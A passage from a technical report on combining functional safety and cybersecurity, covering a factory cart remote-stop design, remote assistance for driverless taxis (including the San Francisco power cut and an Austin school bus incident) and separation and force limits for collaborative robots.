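ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity staff, and ISO/SAE 21434 has a similar requirement, but neither prescribes a joint method. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for automated driving systems, treats cybersecurity as part of the wider safety argument. A carmaker could hold regular meetings and exchange documents under these standards and still not resolve the conflict over the stop command.

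IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually cited as IEC TR 63069, gives guidance on using the general safety standard IEC 61508 with the IEC 62443 security series in industrial systems. It introduces a "security environment", in which all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective, and includes a clause on trade-off analysis. As a technical report, it contains recommendations rather than requirements.

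In *IEC TR 63069*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, Ladkin (2019) objects that safety engineers are supposed to assume the security environment works, although no one is required to check that it is complete. For the carts, this assumption would remove the forged restart from the hazard analysis before anyone had considered it. Ladkin prefers the definition used by the European standards body ETSI, which ties the environment to an explicit list of threats. A safety engineer can then at least see which threats the security team has not addressed. In *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, the computer scientist Martyn Thomas (2020) calls IEC TR 63069 a misleading guide.

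The criticism seems fair, because assumptions about security can pass from one document to the next. For example, a safety communication specification from the OPC Foundation excludes security and assumes that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough. It does require a threat analysis of the final application, so the integrator has to check that assumption.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or IEC TS 63074, identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that are relevant to safety-related controls. It covers authentication, wireless links and remote access, but not deliberate rewiring or physical bypasses, some of which other machinery standards address. The team analysing the carts therefore needs another source of advice on a worker who disables a stop button because of repeated false stops.

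These rules are changing. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) reports that committee members were then considering two opposing proposals for the next edition of IEC 61508. Ladkin's proposal would have required hazard analysis to consider cyber vulnerabilities, while the other would have excluded cybersecurity. IEC's draft text includes binding requirements on malicious action only at the hazard analysis stage. This is closer to Ladkin's proposal, although the draft also refers readers to the report he criticised. In April 2025, a project listed in DIN's *Framework for safety and security* began turning that report into a specification with requirements as well as recommendations.

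### A remote stop for the factory carts

The carts travel at up to 2 metres per second and cross a lane used by lorries. Each cart has a laser scanner that makes it brake for obstacles. A supervisor in a control room can order one cart, or all 40, to stop.

The safety team first works out how much protection the remote stop can provide. If somebody steps out 3 metres ahead, the cart reaches them in 1.5 seconds, and the supervisor may not be looking at the right screen. The team therefore relies on the scanner to prevent such collisions and doesn't count the remote stop as protection against them. If workers have opened a trench 60 metres ahead, the supervisor has almost 30 seconds, so the remote stop can count as a backup. The team then lists the dangerous cases: the stop command doesn't arrive, it arrives late, it stops a cart in the lorry lane, or a cart restarts while a mechanic is kneeling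 beside it.

The security team examines who could cause these events deliberately. An outsider could jam the radio or replay a recorded stop message, and anyone with a stolen login could stop the whole fleet. A forged restart is the most worrying threat because it can move a cart towards someone who believes it is safe. An attacker could also stop several carts in the lorry lane at once and block the route for fire engines, whereas the safety team had considered only a single cart stopping there.

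The joint design below assumes that the yard has marked bays where carts can wait, and that no cart is ever more than 20 metres from one.

| Measure | Conflict it addresses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A button on each cart, with no login, cuts power to the motor and applies the brakes | Anyone nearby can stop a cart, but only one at a time and in person | Pranks; people may be unable to reach a moving cart |
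| The supervisor logs in at the start of the shift, and software signs each stop order | The order carries proof of its origin without delaying the supervisor | A stolen login or an unattended screen |
| After five immediate remote stops in a minute, further carts creep to a bay before stopping | An attacker can't freeze the whole fleet in place, but no stop order is refused | In a real emergency, some carts may move for another 40 seconds |
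| A cart that loses its link creeps to a bay and stops | Carts don't continue unsupervised or stop in the lorry lane | A jammer can still halt production |
| Each restart needs a login and a key turned at the cart | A remote attacker can't move a cart that somebody is repairing | Restarting 40 carts at two minutes each takes 80 minutes |

The limit on stops should not be the only protection in the lorry lane, because an attacker could use the five immediate stops on carts there. The factory can install a traffic light that has no connection to the fleet network and turns red whenever a sensor in the lane detects a cart. IET notes that engineers sometimes can't trade safety against security and have to change the wider system, possibly at extra cost. The light is such a change, but it works only if lorry drivers obey it.

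Authentication also becomes part of the stop function. In a mailing-list exchange, Ladkin agreed with a colleague that a security filter protecting a safety function would need the same level of assurance as the function itself. Suppose the brakes fail on one stop order in 10,000, but the signature check wrongly rejects one genuine order in 1,000. About 11 orders in 10,000 then fail, ten of them because of the check, so better brakes would hardly help. The safety team should test the check with expired keys and incorrect clocks. A cart that receives an unverified stop order could also slow down while the supervisor investigates. This would let an attacker slow the carts with forged messages, so the record of remaining risks should include that possibility.

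Somebody has to accept those risks. The IET expects "the appropriate authority" to resolve genuine conflicts. For the carts, that should be a named manager responsible for both safety and security. The record should also list events that would reopen the decision, such as a stolen login or a new building that hides the lane from lorry drivers.

### Who may override whom under attack

A fixed ranking, such as "people overrule software", fails when an attacker holds the highest position. For the carts, authority works better when it depends on what a command does. Anyone nearby may stop a cart, and no remote command can cancel that stop. A remote stop overrides the cart's planned movement. A stop triggered by the scanner overrides any remote order to move, even a manager's. If a damaged or dazzled scanner strands a cart in the lorry lane, someone standing beside it can use a key to move it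 at walking pace.

This rule needs adjusting for road vehicles, because a sudden stop on a motorway can be as dangerous as continuing. When a passenger or remote assistant asks the car to stop, it should normally look for a safe place to do so. But after suspected contact with a person, the car should stay where it is, as the Cruise crash showed.

Conflicts are harder to resolve when a person wants to overrule the machine's safeguards. The pilots of the 737 MAX needed to overrule faulty software, whereas the captain of the A320 needed someone to overrule his co-pilot, so no fixed ranking of human and machine is right in both cases. Designers can instead consider how much additional harm an override would let an attacker do. A malicious driver can already crash an ordinary car without defeating its automation, so letting drivers override the steering software gives an attacker little extra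 power and may save an honest driver when the software fails. A remote operator with access to 1,000 cars could do far more harm, so each car should enforce its own speed limits and avoid obstacles whatever the operator orders.

A local override also needs limits if it disables other protection, as happened when airline pilots switched off a safety system that was under attack. Where possible, an override should suspend only the suspect function, for a limited time, and leave independent emergency braking on. The vehicle should record who used the override, although this won't deter someone who doesn't expect to survive.

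### How well the joint methods work

Torkildson and colleagues made an unusually detailed comparison of three methods by applying them to Revolt, a 3-metre model of a cargo ship that operators controlled remotely. The methods were FMVEA, STPA with STPA-Sec, and CHASSIS, which begins with diagrams of how people use a system and then considers how each use could go wrong. Excluding a separate step for identifying mitigations, the recorded work totalled 55 hours for FMVEA and 82 for STPA with STPA-Sec. CHASSIS took 82.5 hours, including 15 on a diagram that contained mitigations.

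FMVEA mainly found problems in single components. STPA found cases such as an operator setting a route while the dock was withholding permission because other ships were leaving. CHASSIS found problems in the order of events, such as an operator giving commands before completing the safety and security procedures while the boat's feedback was delayed. The team suggested using STPA-Sec or CHASSIS to find hazards, then FMVEA to rate some of them. They also thought none of the three would be enough for systems that learn.

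The study doesn't establish which method is best. The team tried FMVEA first and CHASSIS last, so the later analyses could have benefited from what the team had already learned about the boat. The researchers also acknowledged that their lists of hazards might be incomplete.

In *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided this learning problem by having two independent teams analyse the same conceptual autonomous ship. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used UFoI-E, which traces uncontrolled flows of information and energy. The researchers compared the two methods on completeness and effort, and recommended combining them. But only one team used each method, so differences in the results could come from the analysts.

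Evidence from cars is no stronger. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* presents a method that merges HARA and TARA, and tests it on emergency braking in the researchers' own experimental vehicle. A case like this can show that engineers can complete an analysis, but not that the resulting car is safer. To test that, researchers would need to give several teams the same system and count how many known hazards, attacks and conflicts each method reveals.

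### Full integration or separate expertise

In the doctoral thesis *The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems*, Piątek (2024) argues that separate safety and security analyses duplicate work and increase errors, and proposes a single, fully integrated process from the earliest design stage. A case study of a motorway driving system found that this process could cut development effort by up to 66.5%, but the figure comes from one case and relies on performance indicators that Piątek defined. The process also includes a weighted score that combines hazards and threats. For the carts, better protection of the factory's delivery records could improve such a score even if a forged restart remained just as dangerous.

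There are also reasons beyond professional habit to keep safety and security work separate. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes two communities with different philosophies, often in separate offices and with unequal numbers of engineers on a project. If they merged, a team could have eight safety engineers and one security specialist, who would struggle to influence the design. The disciplines also disagree about when to stop reducing a risk. The IET explains that UK safety law requires risks to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, while a security team may stop once a risk falls to a level its company has chosen to tolerate. Torkildson and colleagues quote a 1999 warning by Eames and Moffett that a unified approach might hide the conflicts it is supposed to resolve.

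Complete separation is no better. Ladkin gives the example of an airport where one engineer wants the vending machines available around the clock, so the terminal must stay open, while another wants the terminal open only when guards are on duty. Each requirement makes sense, but if the engineers work independently, nobody is responsible for comparing the two requirements.

For most projects, separate safety and security analyses with compulsory exchanges between the two teams are the better choice. The teams can share a diagram of commands and feedback but keep their ratings separate, and a manager with authority over both can settle disagreements they can't resolve. A small company may have to give both jobs to one person, who should bring in an outside reviewer from the discipline they know less well. The first exchange must happen before the company fixes the layout and budget, because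 a late software change can't replace physical equipment such as a traffic light in a lorry lane.

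## Running driverless fleets with remote staff

The people who support a driverless taxi may be on another continent, whereas the supervisor of the 40 factory carts can walk out to the yard when something goes wrong. Remote staff help whichever car needs them next, and the fleet makes commercial sense only if a few of them can support many cars. The safety argument therefore has to cover what happens when they are slow, make mistakes, lose their connection or are all busy at once.

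### Who performs the driving task

Companies call this work "fleet response", "TeleGuidance" or "remote vehicle assistance", but the names reveal little about who is driving.

| Type of support | What the distant person does | Who performs the driving task | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches the vehicle's position and condition | The vehicle | Staff may not learn of a problem |
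| Remote assistance | Answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path | The vehicle | The vehicle must manage without an answer, or stop |
| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The distant person | Nobody is driving until the vehicle stops itself |

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven replied that their vehicles normally drive themselves and that staff only assist. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, gave a typical reply in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). It said that its specialists can only offer advice, which the lorry follows only if it can find a safe way to do so.

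Some commands are harder to classify. When a car operated by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has stopped in a fast lane beside a hard shoulder, a specialist can prompt it to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph (3 km/h) and a fixed steering angle. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving and told the senator that it had used the tool only in training. But the specialist chooses when the car moves and in which direction, so a hazard analysis should treat the command as remote driving.

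### One request, from question to answer

Waymo's letter to the senator describes how an ordinary request works. For example, a Waymo car might come up behind a van that is half blocking the lane.

1. The car sends a question to a remote centre. It may do so even when it is confident enough to proceed.
2. Software assigns the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request. Meanwhile the car keeps driving, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before anyone replies.
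3. The agent studies the scene and answers, or suggests a path round the van.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. It can follow the suggestion, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.
5. The system logs the exchange, and the agent becomes available to another car.

On average, the car receives an answer within seconds. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car typically stops first and sends a plan to a remote agent, who can approve it or suggest something else, such as two successive lane changes. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out.

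The fourth step is the main protection against bad advice. It works well for physical obstacles, since the car can detect a cyclist even if an agent draws a path through them. It is much weaker when the agent has to interpret a situation, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through. The car requested help because it could not interpret the situation itself, so it has little to check the agent's answer against.

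### What the companies disclosed

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff dealt with collisions and the emergency services. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, gives a larger fleet size for June, so the ratio may have changed.

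Tesla was the only company to report that its remote staff can drive a car directly. Its letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). They can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination.

The senator's staff asked follow-up questions about delay and published the results in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

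| Company | Direct control by remote staff | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | Not given |
| May Mobility | None | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | None | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | None | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | The 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | None | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and told the senator only that requests per mile had fallen. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The drop shows that its cars have got better at passing these obstacles, but the percentages don't measure how often the cars need help.

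Futurism quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, as arguing that the rates are kept secret because they would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right, but a raw rate would also be easy to misread. A car that requests remote help in every doubtful case could generate more requests than a reckless one. Regulators would learn more from three numbers together: requests per mile, the share of requests in which a human answer changed what the car did, and the wait times of the 1% of cars that waited longest. Companies worried about competitors could report these numbers in confidence.

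### How far a car travels during a delay

A remote driver sees the road late, because the video takes time to arrive, and the driver's command then takes time to travel back. The distance the car covers in the meantime is

d = v × (t_up + t_down)

where v is the car's speed and the two times are the delays in each direction. The table assumes equal delays both ways, using three of the one-way figures that companies reported.

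| Assumed delay each way | 16 km/h (10 mph) | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 1.3 m | 4.2 m | 10 m |
| 250 ms | 2.2 m | 6.9 m | 16.7 m |
| 500 ms | 4.4 m | 13.9 m | 33.3 m |

The person's reaction time adds to these distances. If the delay is 250 ms each way, the person reacts in 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a remotely driven car at Tesla's 10 mph limit needs about 12 metres to stop. The link delay accounts for just over two of those metres. The speed limit keeps the delay manageable, but a remote driver could not stop in time for a child who stepped out five metres ahead. To avoid hitting the child, the car must brake by itself, even while a person is steering. Tesla's letter lists limits on speed and acceleration and a check on the connection, but doesn't mention automatic braking.

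Delay matters much less for remote assistance, because the agent takes far longer to answer than the signal takes to travel. If the agent takes ten seconds, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 50 metres. Sending the question to Manila instead of Michigan adds a tenth of a second each way, in which time the cyclist travels one more metre. If a tenth of a second could make an answer dangerous, the agent's response time has already made it out of date. The senator's report therefore overstates the risk when it treats Waymo's longer overseas delay as serious. The report's stronger objection is that the overseas agents, roughly half of the workforce, don't need a US driving licence. Waymo trains them on local road rules and requires a Philippine licence, but someone who has never driven in Texas may be slower to recognise what a Texan driver would.

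### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of agents occupied at any moment is

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request / 60

The rates and handling times below are assumptions, because the companies withhold their rates. The first column is for Waymo's fleet in February 2026, and the second is for a hypothetical disruption that affects half of that fleet.

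| | Ordinary day | Widespread disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Requests per vehicle | One every two hours | Six an hour |
| Time per request | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Agents busy on average | 12.5 | 150 |

On the ordinary day, 70 agents would be busy less than a fifth of the time, which leaves ample room for breaks and uneven demand. The disruption involves half as many cars but requires 12 times as many agents, more than twice the number the company has.

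Working without a break, 70 agents can answer 70 requests a minute, so each of the 1,500 cars gets an answer about once every 21 minutes. In that time, it drives for nine minutes, waits for 11 and is helped for one. At any moment about 800 cars are waiting, many of them in the road. A company that planned its staffing from average demand would see no sign of this problem before it happened.

### The San Francisco power cut

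On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check early on, when it had few cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

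SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That would be about half of the company's national fleet, so the count may include cars that stalled more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city also complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond. At a hearing in March, the company apologised but would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

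Stopping to request confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights were out was a sensible precaution for each car. But one event led hundreds of cars to send requests at once, much as one leaking connector can disable both channels of a duplicated steering system. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A safety case that examines one car at a time would miss this problem. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each car separately may not realise that one has to move first.

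More staff would have solved only part of the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which can keep a car's requests for help from reaching an agent. Waymo's main response was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively and need less help from agents. Zoox monitors its agents' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available when it is high. This reduces new trips but doesn't help cars already in traffic.

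A fleet operator should therefore decide in advance how long a queue it will tolerate. For instance, once the average wait passes one minute, the system could refuse new bookings and send cars to park outside the affected area while they can still get there. Waymo eventually paused its service and had its cars pull over, but many were already stuck. The operator could also let one agent give one answer for all the cars at the same junction. That would greatly shorten the queue, but a single mistake would affect all those cars.

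### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote agents sometimes make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. The car then prompted a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

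These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The senator's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US licence or saw outdated images. A missing licence seems unlikely, because the agents without US licences work in the Philippines. Outdated images are possible, but an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when both the bus and the car were standing still. A poor image, a hurried glance or a badly worded question would fit the known facts at least as well.

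Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. In Austin, the car had already selected the safe action but abandoned it because of the agent's advice. No obstacle blocked its path, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The agent was meant to be a backup but made the encounter more dangerous than it would have been had the car waited.

A wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by half a minute, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child, so the design should require more evidence for an answer that lets a car proceed past a legal stop. It could require a second agent to agree, or keep the car stopped while it detects flashing red lights. If each agent gives a wrong "no" once in 500 cases and their errors are independent, both would do so once in 250,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would see the same images.

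Waymo's difficulty with school buses goes beyond the agent's error. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct their software, after repeated violations in Austin. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further incident there on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). In January, Waymo told CBS News that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so that could be true on average even if a fault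 still needs fixing.

Remote staff can also be valuable. When a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the car stopped in its lane. NTSB investigators found that an agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. The Cruise crash showed that this is the right order after a car hits a person. It is worrying that, according to Waymo's letter, its cars will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not a human has confirmed it. Waymo should have to show that its cars can distinguish a minor scrape from a collision that leaves a person under the car.

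### When the link fails or an intruder controls it

A remotely driven car has no driver once the link fails, so it has to detect the loss and brake within a fraction of a second. A remotely assisted car has more options because it drives itself. Waymo's cars can carry on until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries can leave the motorway. If a car needs a person's help to perform its minimal risk manoeuvre, the company can't claim that the car is safe without a link.

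Fleets also need a rule for answers that arrive late. A message that an agent sent before the connection dropped may reach the car a minute later, after a pedestrian has stepped into the gap. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. A careful design would also link each answer to the scene that prompted it, so the car can discard the answer if the scene has changed.

Stopping whenever the link fails is a reasonable rule for one car but a poor one for a fleet, because a mobile network failure would strand every car in the district. A car that can manage the rest of its route alone should be allowed to leave the area before stopping. Staff can't see it or order it to stop while it is out of contact, so the company should keep its cars out of places where that risk is too high, such as near a large fire.

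A working link can be more dangerous than a broken one if an intruder is using it. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reports that Markey's first letter to the companies warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". This seems overstated for Waymo, since its agents can't remotely steer cars in ordinary traffic, and a centre in Michigan could also be seized. But intruders could still do harm by sending cars false advice. If they captured 35 workstations and sent a false answer from each one every 30 seconds, 70 cars a minute could receive advice as bad as the answer in Austin.

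The companies' defences are mostly meant to keep unauthorised people out. They encrypt the link, and several require agents to log in with more than a password. Waymo also enforces each agent's certification through systems that agents can't access. Those measures would not stop a genuine agent who was bribed or threatened, so the cars need built-in limits on what any agent's answer can permit. Companies should also watch for unusual patterns, such as one account approving far more manoeuvres than other agents' accounts, and be able to disconnect a centre within seconds.

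Waymo can practically disconnect a site because it has four, and the system automatically moves work to the others. If the company cut off its Philippine centres, it would still have about 35 agents, nearly three times as many as the ordinary load requires in the example above. But if an attacker waited for a power cut, those 35 would face enough work for 150. The company should therefore rehearse losing a centre during a surge.

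### What the rules require

Germany regulates remote assistance and remote driving separately. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act created the role of "technical supervision", a named person who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the automated system off. The supervisor doesn't drive or watch continuously. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the link breaks or an intruder gains access to the link. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025, as a five-year trial, and treats the remote operator as the legal driver. German regulators can therefore classify a command as assistance or driving, and Tesla's 10 mph control would clearly be remote driving.

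EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives a "remote intervention operator" the same limited powers as the on-board operator, provided they can be used safely from outside the vehicle. Neither operator may drive it. The regulation covers type approval, so national law still decides who may operate such a vehicle on the road, and German law provides for a technical supervisor.

The United States has no federal standard for delay in remote assistance, and state rules vary. California requires training for remote operators, and Zoox says in its letter that it meets this standard. Under a state law, AB 1777, California's emergency services can also order a fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. That would be hard to do with 800 cars waiting for an answer. Florida requires a "remote human operator" to be in the United States and hold a US licence,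 but its definition covers people who supervise or perform driving. A company could argue that an agent in Manila who answers one question does neither. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a federal bill on where agents work, what qualifications they need, how long the delay may be and what companies must report.

The UN rules of June 2026 don't clearly define the central terms. The draft regulation mentioned remote functions 19 times but defined only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The draft also used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", which lawyers could read as different things. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would explain that both terms mean that the vehicle needs support with a tactical decision, such as whether to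 pass an obstacle, but still performs the entire driving task. However, the official guidance creates no new obligations, and the working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original texts don't address (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

ISO/PAS 26361, a specification that the UN drafts describe as upcoming, is meant to define the missing terms. People working on it have offered the UN group separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. With agreed terms, a regulator could compare two companies' intervention rates or decide whether a 2 mph nudge counts as driving. Definitions alone won't determine how many agents a fleet needs during a power cut, or how sure an agent must be before sending a car past a school bus.

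## Setting limits for robots that share space with workers

Unlike a remote agent advising a robotaxi, someone loading parts beside a robot arm is within the machine's reach and may have only a fraction of a second to get out of the way. The rules for such workplaces therefore rely on the worker as little as possible. Except during hand guiding, the robot has to remain safe even if the worker is tired, distracted or facing the other way.

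The main standard is ISO 10218, which covers the robot in Part 1 and the finished installation in Part 2. Its 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together. According to the safety-switch maker IDEC, it also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The new wording is better because safety depends on the tool and the task as well as the arm. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, an account of the changes in Machine Design, a robot maker expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

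The new edition also divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, which sells machinery-safety software, explains that Class I covers very weak robots, whose safety controls usually need only performance level b. That level permits up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most robots are in Class II and must meet stricter requirements, typically level d, which permits up to one such failure in a million hours.

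### Four ways to share a workspace

Suppose a worker places gearbox housings on a fixture and a robot arm tightens the bolts. The integrator can choose among four arrangements or combine them.

With *monitored standstill*, the arm stops before the worker reaches it and holds its position with the motors powered. A separate safety function monitors that position and cuts the power if the arm moves. With *hand guiding*, the worker leads the arm by a handle near the tool. *Speed and separation monitoring* lets the worker and the arm move at the same time, but the arm slows or stops if the worker comes too close. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury.

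| Arrangement | Who starts the arm | What stops it | Who redirects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | The program, once the area is empty | The worker's arrival | Nobody while the worker is inside |
| Hand guiding | The worker, by holding a switch | Releasing the switch | The worker |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The program, once the worker is far enough away | The worker coming too close | The program |
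| Power and force limiting | The program | Contact above a set force | The program, though some arms yield to a push |

An emergency stop button is available in all four. It is a last resort, since a worker whose hand is already trapped may be unable to reach it.

Automatic restarting saves time but relies on sensors to detect whether everyone has left. If two people enter and one walks out, the robot arm must not restart while the other is crouching behind a fixture. An integrator who can't cover that spot with a sensor should require someone outside to press a restart button from a place where they can see the whole area.

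Power and force limiting doesn't depend on detecting people, so it still works if an intruder blinds the scanner and defeats separation monitoring. Weak motors limit an arm's force even during an attack, but if software sets the limit on a strong arm, an intruder may be able to raise it.

### Enabling switches and operating modes

Programmers sometimes need to stand next to a moving robot arm with the fence open. They hold a three-position enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is half pressed. The arm stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

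In this manual mode, ISO 10218 normally limits the arm to 250 mm per second. At that speed, the arm travels 12.5 cm in the half second a person might take to react, and then farther while it brakes. The switch protects only the person holding it, so a colleague on the far side of the arm needs their own switch or has to stay out.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets legal requirements for mode selection from 20 January 2027. The chosen mode must override every other control except the emergency stop. A mode that lets the machine run with a guard open must disable the other modes, require sustained action on a control, reduce the risk from movement and prevent a sensor from triggering a hazardous function. A manufacturer that can't meet all four conditions must protect the area in another way.

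The selector can be a lockable switch or another method that restricts functions to certain operators. This allows selection through software, which is the suspected weakness in ABB's YuMi robot. An enabling switch wired to the motor power is harder to defeat.

### Working out the separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the arm must be stationary by the time a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that can close the gap:

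S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the arm's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and begin braking, and T_s is the time the arm takes to stop. The table shows a worked example of the formula for a laser scanner mounted 30 cm above the floor.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person's walk until the arm has stopped | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 s + 0.3 s | 0.64 m |
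| v_r·T_r | The arm's travel before it brakes | 1 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| B | The arm's braking distance | Even braking over 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C | Reach ahead of the detected part of the body | Leaning over the scanner beam | 1.08 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Scanner error | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the arm's position | Joint sensor error | 0.02 m |
| S | | | 2.09 m |

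The reach allowance is more than half the total because the scanner detects ankles, while a hand may be a metre ahead of them. It comes from a long-used formula in ISO 13855: 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the beam. The walking speed is the usual assumption when the system doesn't measure how fast people move. For someone running at 3 m/s, the total separation would need to be 2.65 metres.

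Each extra tenth of a second of detection time adds 26 cm to the required distance, because the person and the arm both move during the delay. If the integrator replaces the scanner with a camera system that takes 0.5 seconds, and everything else stays the same, the distance grows to 3.13 metres. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s as the worker approaches reduces the distance to 1.51 metres, assuming the original scanner and equally hard braking.

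These figures are valid only if the reaction time doesn't change. Suppose a network fault or an attacker delays the scanner's messages by 0.4 seconds, but the controller still uses 2.09 metres. The robot would stop about 16 cm from a person who walked in with their arms at their sides, so the installation might seem to pass a test done that way, but the robot would hit someone who was reaching forward. The controller should therefore check the age of every message and stop the arm if one is late. The integrator also has to measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load and the arm fully extended, then repeat the test as the brakes wear.

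### How hard may a robot touch someone?

ISO/TS 15066 sets force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. The pressure limits come largely from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported the onset of pain. The force limits draw on earlier studies.

The pressure limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by that pressure. The limits are meant to prevent injury, but many people will find contact at the limit unpleasant.

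Researchers use pain as a practical substitute for injury because they can't ethically injure volunteers to find out where harm begins. These experiments press slowly on the body, which differs from a sudden knock. For a brief impact in which the body part can move away, the specification generally doubles the limits, based on a review of other research, but it allows no increase for the head. The force limit for the face is 65 newtons, roughly the weight of 6.6 kg, and integrators are expected to keep the robot's arm away from the face.

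To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the collision as two masses meeting through a spring. If all the energy of their relative movement goes into compressing the spring, then

½μv² = F²/2k, so v = F/√(μk)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass, given by 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r, where m_h is the mass of the body part and m_r is the effective mass of the robot. The robot's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load has an effective mass of 15 kg.

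| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
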